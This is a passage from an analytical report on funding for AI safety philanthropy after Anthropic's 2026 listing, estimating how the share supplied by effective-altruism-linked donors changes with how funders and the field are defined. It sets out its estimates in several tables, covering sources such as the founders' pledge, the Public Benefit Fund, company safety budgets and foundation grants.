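Chuzeville doubts that the field could use the money at once. In his scenario, the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, about $20 billion would pile up by 2032, and the field could not spend a full year's funding until 2033. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $0.92 billion in 2026, but some of its grants last several years, so recipients will spend the money more slowly. Organisations may also grow faster than he assumes if donors pay for the growth in advance, as Coefficient Giving is trying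 to do.

### What Anthropic's listing has brought so far

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (KQED, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*), earlier than the 2028 jump in Chuzeville's model. At the listing price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledge is 43% more than Chuzeville's pool for the founders. If the rest of his model held, his estimate of their yearly giving to AI safety would rise from $3.68 billion to about $5.3 billion.

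Anthropic has also created a Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned company that can give to nonprofits or pay people directly. It holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $80 billion soon after the listing. The fund can receive another 2 percentage points each time the valuation rises by more than 50% over the listing price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Employees may have promised a further $23 billion in shares, and Anthropic could add about $53 billion to match their gifts.

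Little of this is likely to be outside money for AI safety. Anthropic plans to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company, according to Olson, and the new fund is for other kinds of giving. The employees' gifts look more promising, since TechCrunch's interviews suggested that they would probably go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety. But Woo notes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to the movement, so a large share of this money may be EA-linked. Tuna and Moskovitz also moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any returns would go to philanthropy, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

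The gifts publicly known shortly after the listing were for other causes. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, separately from the Public Benefit Fund. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder was about to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund for trials of public policies. This may be the same money, so adding the two commitments could count it twice.

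Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then put shares into donor-advised funds, which can hold the money for years before a charity receives it. A tally of donations would include the money as soon as it entered the fund, before the donor had chosen a cause, but a tally of grants would include it only once it went to a charity.

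## How the share changes with the boundaries drawn

Effective altruist funders supplied 97% or 98% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, counting only money that clearly came from outside. That count leaves out company and government spending, treats almost every funder except Schmidt Sciences as EA-linked, and includes only work on catastrophic harm. A compiler could reasonably make each of these choices differently. Changing only the definitions of "EA-linked" and "AI safety" can lower the 2025 share to 52%.

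### Which money counts

The table starts with McAleese's three funds and adds his estimates of company, university and individual spending in 2023 one at a time. It counts money from the three funds and from members of Giving What We Can as EA-linked, and the rest as coming from outside the movement.

| What the compiler counts in 2023 | EA-linked ($ million) | Total ($ million) | EA-linked share |
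|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF | 80.3 | 80.3 | 100% |
| Adds $1 million each from Giving What We Can members and other individuals | 81.3 | 82.3 | 99% |
| Adds $20 million in company grant programmes | 81.3 | 102.3 | 79% |
| Adds $32 million for company safety teams | 81.3 | 134.3 | 61% |
| Adds $11 million for academic research | 81.3 | 145.3 | 56% |

The $20 million is for the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's research grants. The companies announced these so late in 2023 that little of the money can have reached researchers that year. Without the $20 million, the EA-linked share in the last row would be 65% (81.3 ÷ 125.3).

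McAleese got the $32 million by guessing how many people worked on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture. He multiplied each headcount by roughly twice the team's typical salary, to cover taxes, offices and computing. For Anthropic, that meant 10 to 40 people at about $600,000 each. His range for all four companies was $19 million to $54 million, which puts the share in the last row between 61% and 49%. He thought the estimate was probably low, because companies probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

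The academic figure combines $1 million of ordinary research funding with the $10 million a year that the National Science Foundation announced for 2023 and 2024. McAleese kept the first part small because he believed most university groups working on AI safety relied on funders such as Open Philanthropy. Others argue that universities do much related work on subjects such as robustness and transparency. McAleese counted some of that work in his upper estimate of $64 million, which would lower the share to 41% (81.3 ÷ 198.3).

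Some dollars probably appear twice in the table. Open Philanthropy's figure may already include its $2.5 million a year for the National Science Foundation's programme. Members of Giving What We Can often give through the LTFF, and Tallinn contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Correcting for the Open Philanthropy money changes the share by one or two percentage points, and the other overlaps are probably no larger.

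Counting government money could change the share far more. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on AI models, whose work would include communication about AI risk and international coordination. This is more than the three funds gave together. Adding it would lower the EA-linked share from 56% to 30% (81.3 ÷ 270.3), although the taskforce cannot have spent the whole sum in 2023.

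The best reason to exclude company and government money is that nonprofits cannot use it to replace a lost grant. Anthropic's safety budget pays Anthropic's staff, and a research group that loses Good Ventures' support cannot apply for a share. An estimate of how much the field's nonprofits depend on effective altruist donors should therefore count only gifts. There is good reason to include companies when estimating who pays for the science, since their safety teams publish work on the same problems.

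Company spending has grown since 2023, but no comparable estimate covers 2025. On the widest definition, effective altruist funders gave about $498 million in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million. If company spending were counted, it would have to reach $488 million to bring the EA-linked share down to half. At $600,000 per researcher, that would pay for about 810 researchers. Higher pay or larger computing budgets would reduce the number.

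### Who counts as EA-linked

The table starts with the two grantmakers that have the clearest ties to effective altruism and then adds others. The first column of shares uses the figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, including $409 million for Coefficient Giving. The second replaces that figure with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed. The last uses the bulletin's 2026 forecast.

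| Funders counted as EA-linked | 2025, with $409 million | 2025, with $351 million | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and the LTFF (now the Transformative AI Fund) | 72% | 69% | 54% |
| Adds Longview | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Adds Macroscopic | 88% | 87% | 70% |
| Adds SFF | 95% | 94% | 74% |
| Adds the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund (and, in 2026, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact) | 98% | 98% | 79% |
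| Adds Astralis | no figure | no figure | 85% |

Counting or excluding Longview's money changes the share most. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to donors, so anyone classifying money by donor would need to know who those donors are. McAleese's impression that much of the money came from Open Philanthropy supports counting it. But Longview now looks for clients who can give at least $1 million a year, some of whom may have no connection to effective altruism.

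The main reason to count Macroscopic as an effective altruist funder is that it works on both AI and animal welfare, a combination that is common among effective altruists and unusual elsewhere. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund both pass on money from many donors, so their ties to effective altruism are harder to establish. Together they supplied 4% of the 2025 total.

The next table shows the EA-linked share with each of the most disputed donors counted first as outside the movement and then as inside it, while all the other classifications stay the same. The 2025 figures use $351 million for Coefficient Giving. The figure for Anthropic's staff is invented, because nobody has published what they give to AI safety.

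| Donor and year | Share if outside | Share if EA-linked |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 2023 | 63% | 100% |
| Tallinn, 2025 | 91% | 98% |
| Buterin, 2021, leaving out his tokens for the Future of Life Institute | 74% | 79% |
| Buterin, 2021, counting the tokens at their full paper value | 7% | 98% |
| Buterin, 2025, through the Future of Life Institute's $26.7 million in grants | 93% | 98% |
| Astralis donors, 2026 | 79% | 85% |
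| Anthropic staff, if they gave $500 million in 2026 | 63% | 84% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants tie Jaan Tallinn to effective altruism, but his stated priorities do not depend on its ideas. He wants to restrict AI through data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, and to support uses of AI that set a good example, such as healthcare technology.

Concern about AI risk is also older than effective altruism. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff, traces that concern to transhumanists and then to the rationality community around MIRI. MIRI was founded in 2000, before the name "effective altruism" appeared in 2011, and its early supporters included the investor Peter Thiel. A donor could therefore come to AI safety through MIRI's circle without adopting effective altruism, and Tallinn supports several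 projects in that circle, including Lightcone Commons.

Tallinn counts as EA-linked here because the definition requires only documented ties. A count of how many people control the money should still list him separately from Moskovitz, since the two can disagree. His classification also affects the share less than it used to, because SFF's part of the counted money fell from 37% in 2023 to 7% in 2025. SFF's 2026 round also includes Moskovitz's money, which counts as EA-linked even if Tallinn's does not.

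Vitalik Buterin's gifts went to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, neither of which is an effective altruist body as the LTFF was. Since these gifts do not establish a tie to the movement, he fits better as an outside donor, though with less certainty than the Schmidts. The two 2021 rows show why a compiler should first decide how to count the tokens. If the total includes their full value, Buterin's classification changes the share by 91 percentage points.

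A job at an AI company is poor evidence of a donor's views. Anthropic's founders, for example, describe their relation to effective altruism in different ways, so no single label fits them. Employees' descriptions of themselves are better evidence, followed by the funds and advisers they choose.

Astralis refuses money from AI company employees, which rules out one group of likely effective altruist donors. We can tell from its grantees that it funds AI safety, but we can learn little from them about who its donors are. Some of its money may be linked to effective altruism and some not, so the share is better reported as a range from 79% to 85% than as either figure alone.

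### What counts as AI safety

Campos and Schiff define their sector as the people and organisations that "seek to mitigate extreme AI-related risks through and with private philanthropy". The definition includes foundations with no interest in effective altruism if they fund work on catastrophic AI risk, but excludes company budgets and government grants.

They separate this sector from AI ethics, which developed around problems such as bias, accountability and the power of technology companies. They admit the line is rough. Both groups worry about manipulation, misinformation, privacy and job losses, and both want independent audits of AI systems.

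Their chapter calls effective altruism "even dominant" in the sector but gives no total from which to calculate a share. It puts Open Philanthropy's grants at $330 million by 2023, close to McAleese's $336 million. Adding McAleese's totals for SFF ($53 million), the LTFF (about $10 million) and the FTX Future Fund ($32 million) to the chapter's $330 million gives $425 million, of which Open Philanthropy supplied 78%.

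That percentage depends on leaving out OpenAI's first donors. Campos and Schiff include in their history the $1 billion that Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others put behind OpenAI in 2015, when it was a nonprofit. Counting that money and Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute would cut Open Philanthropy's share to 23% (330 ÷ 1,435). There are good reasons to leave out the $1 billion, because the founders announced it as a commitment and OpenAI put most of its effort into building AI. The second reason also applies to the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, so for consistency that should be left out too, which would make the share 76% (300 ÷ 395).

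#### Adding philanthropy on present harms

Large American foundations fund many projects on the present effects of AI. In November 2023 ten of them, including Packard and Ford, promised $200 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The money was meant to help identify misuse, limit harm to rights and security, develop global standards and promote responsible use in areas such as health. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which specialises in AI and data, gave $66.4 million to 148 organisations that year, according to its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023).

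The table adds this money to the three funds' $80.3 million, all of which it counts as EA-linked. Some rows show the result if the ten foundations spread their pledge evenly over five years. Others show the result if a quarter of the pledge, corresponding to one of the four aims, was for AI safety in the narrow sense.

| What the compiler adds for 2023 | Added ($ million) | Total ($ million) | EA-linked share |
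|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80.3 | 100% |
| A quarter of the pledge, over five years | 10 | 90.3 | 89% |
| A quarter of the pledge, all in 2023 | 50 | 130.3 | 62% |
| McGovern's grants | 66.4 | 146.7 | 55% |
| McGovern's grants and the whole pledge, over five years | 106.4 | 186.7 | 43% |
| McGovern's grants and the whole pledge, all in 2023 | 266.4 | 346.7 | 23% |

The most reasonable figure for the broad sense is 43%, because the foundations announced their pledge only weeks before the year ended. It may still be too high, since a full count of commitments to ethical AI would lower the EA-linked share further. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* refers to hundreds of millions of dollars in such commitments, including $30 million from the Knight Foundation for a technology ethics institute at Georgetown University and $3 million from the Kavli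 Foundation for two ethics centres.

By 2025 the same change made less difference. McGovern's AI grants that year came to more than $75 million, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). Counting one-fifth of Humanity AI's five-year pledge would add $100 million. The strict column below counts only Coefficient Giving and the LTFF as EA-linked, while the wide column counts every funder in the 2025 total except Schmidt Sciences.

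| What the compiler adds for 2025 | Total ($ million) | EA-linked share, strict | EA-linked share, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 508 | 69% | 98% |
| Half of McGovern's grants | 546 | 65% | 91% |
| All of McGovern's grants | 583 | 60% | 85% |
| All of McGovern's grants and a year of Humanity AI's pledge | 683 | 52% | 73% |

Adding McGovern's grants lowers the wide share by 45 percentage points in 2023 and by 13 in 2025. McGovern's giving rose by about 13% between those years, while the EA-linked money in the tallies grew sixfold, partly because the later figures include more funders and unpublished grants.

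Both additions for 2025 are generous. McGovern's grants helped Digital Green expand AI-based advice to small farmers and Direct Relief forecast the need for medical supplies. These projects use AI but don't reduce harm from it, so counting half of the money may be more accurate. Humanity AI announced its pledge in October 2025, and the Ford Foundation published *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* in May 2026. That $18 million is less than 4% of the pledge. The grants include $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to train journalists who report on AI and $3 million for a civic project led by the research institute Data & Society. If Humanity AI's money is counted only when granted, the last row for 2025 returns to 60% and 85%.

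The best argument for the broad sense is that many projects do not fit on either side of the line. The Ford Foundation's *Institute for Advanced Study* records $200,000 for a working group on AI policy that deals with "near- and long-term harms". Someone using the narrow sense has to decide whether to count all, part or none of that grant. Campos and Schiff report a proposal by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone to replace the split between short-term and long-term work with four separate questions about which AI capabilities matter, whether the harm is present or future, how certain it is, and whether it is extreme. Under this proposal, an audit of a present-day system for signs of deception could concern both the present and extreme risk.

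The narrow sense is more useful for judging how much AI safety work depends on effective altruist funders. A laboratory that studies whether AI systems might resist human control cannot replace a lost grant with money for farm advice or journalism training. Counting that money in the total makes the laboratory's funding look more secure than it is. McAleese's percentages use the narrow sense, so applying them to all philanthropy concerned with AI overstates Open Philanthropy's influence.

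#### Biosecurity and movement building

Grants for biosecurity and for the effective altruism community are also borderline cases. One reason to count biosecurity is that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but better vaccines also protect people against natural diseases. Community groups recruit students who may become AI safety researchers, though some may go into global health or animal welfare instead.

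Grant lists rarely make it easy to separate AI safety from other causes. One of Coefficient Giving's open calls for proposals covers events on catastrophic risk, effective altruism and related topics, so two grants made under it may have quite different purposes. BlueDot Impact makes small grants for both AI safety and biosecurity. The ten projects BlueDot listed in November 2026 for people seeking start-up money were all in biosecurity, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

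In 2025 almost all of this borderline money came from effective altruist funders, so including it raises their share. For example, leaving out Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund lowers the strict share from 72% to 68% (325 ÷ 481). The wide share stays at 98%, because the numerator and the total shrink by about the same proportion.

The 2026 forecast is more sensitive because it includes more outside money. If a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million went to model safety, one of its four areas, and the compiler counted only that quarter, the EA-linked share would rise from 79% to 88% (1,472 ÷ 1,664.5).

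Coefficient Giving's part of that forecast has a similar problem, because the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes the funder's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which normally include biosecurity. If $200 million of it went to biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding would fall from 54% to 48% (800 ÷ 1,652). The claim that one funder will supply more than half in 2026 therefore depends on how much of the $1 billion goes to other risks.

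### Whether insiders count only the funders they know

Most of the people who compile these tallies work in or close to the effective altruism movement. They may find its funders easily and overlook foundations they have never dealt with. The high EA-linked share in the tallies would then be a result of those omissions.

The 100% share in McAleese's list follows from his choice of funds. The bulletin's 13 funders include none of Humanity AI's ten members. Manifund's database, Trace, covers far more funders. The 25 sources Manifund lists for it include the grant lists of Coefficient Giving, EA Funds, SFF, Longview and Macroscopic, but none from Ford, MacArthur, Packard or McGovern. Grants by those four foundations can enter Trace only through more general sources, such as US tax filings.

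Compilers outside the effective altruist movement start with different funders. For its review of philanthropy on AI and society, the European AI & Society Fund (2023) interviewed 11 foundations based in Europe, researched 32 more, and spoke to a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation about the United States. That approach would find foundations that appear in none of the AI safety tallies, but it would also cover a wider subject, so the two kinds of list differ partly because they define the field differently.

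In *What proportion of total EA funding comes from Open Philanthropy*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that the more broadly people define an effective altruist charity, the more its funding will seem to come from outside the movement. The Against Malaria Foundation and UNICEF both receive money from donors who have never heard of effective altruism. In AI safety, a university laboratory that studies software reliability is in a similar position.

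The usual explanation for the missing foundations is that they give little to AI safety in the narrow sense. The Packard Foundation's grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety support this, since they totaled only $300,000 in 2025. The wide EA-linked share for 2025 would fall to half only if the estimate had missed about $488 million from outside the movement, more than 1,600 times the amount of those Packard grants. If only Coefficient Giving and the LTFF count as EA-linked, the missing amount would still have to be $196 million.

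The reply is weaker for 2023, when the three funds gave only $80.3 million. Outside grants of the same amount would have halved the share, and a quarter of the ten foundations' pledge would have supplied $50 million of that if they had paid it at once. The payment schedule and the purpose of each grant therefore matter more for 2023 than for 2025. Under the broad definition, the objection holds for both years because the tallies omit large funders whose work that definition includes.

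Insiders also find some money that public records omit, such as unpublished commitments. An estimate based only on those records might include more foundations but would understate the movement's own giving.

Counting the gifts that recipients report would test the objection more directly. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists every gift of $70,000 or more to the research group. A compiler who collected such lists from a few dozen organisations would find outside donors without already knowing their names. The choice of organisations could reintroduce the same bias, so the sample would need to include university groups and others with no ties to effective altruism.

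The two methods can also give different amounts for the same grant. Epoch AI lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving committed to it over three years. If that entry is the first year's instalment, counting Epoch's income would give $45 million less from Coefficient Giving in 2026 than counting the full commitment.
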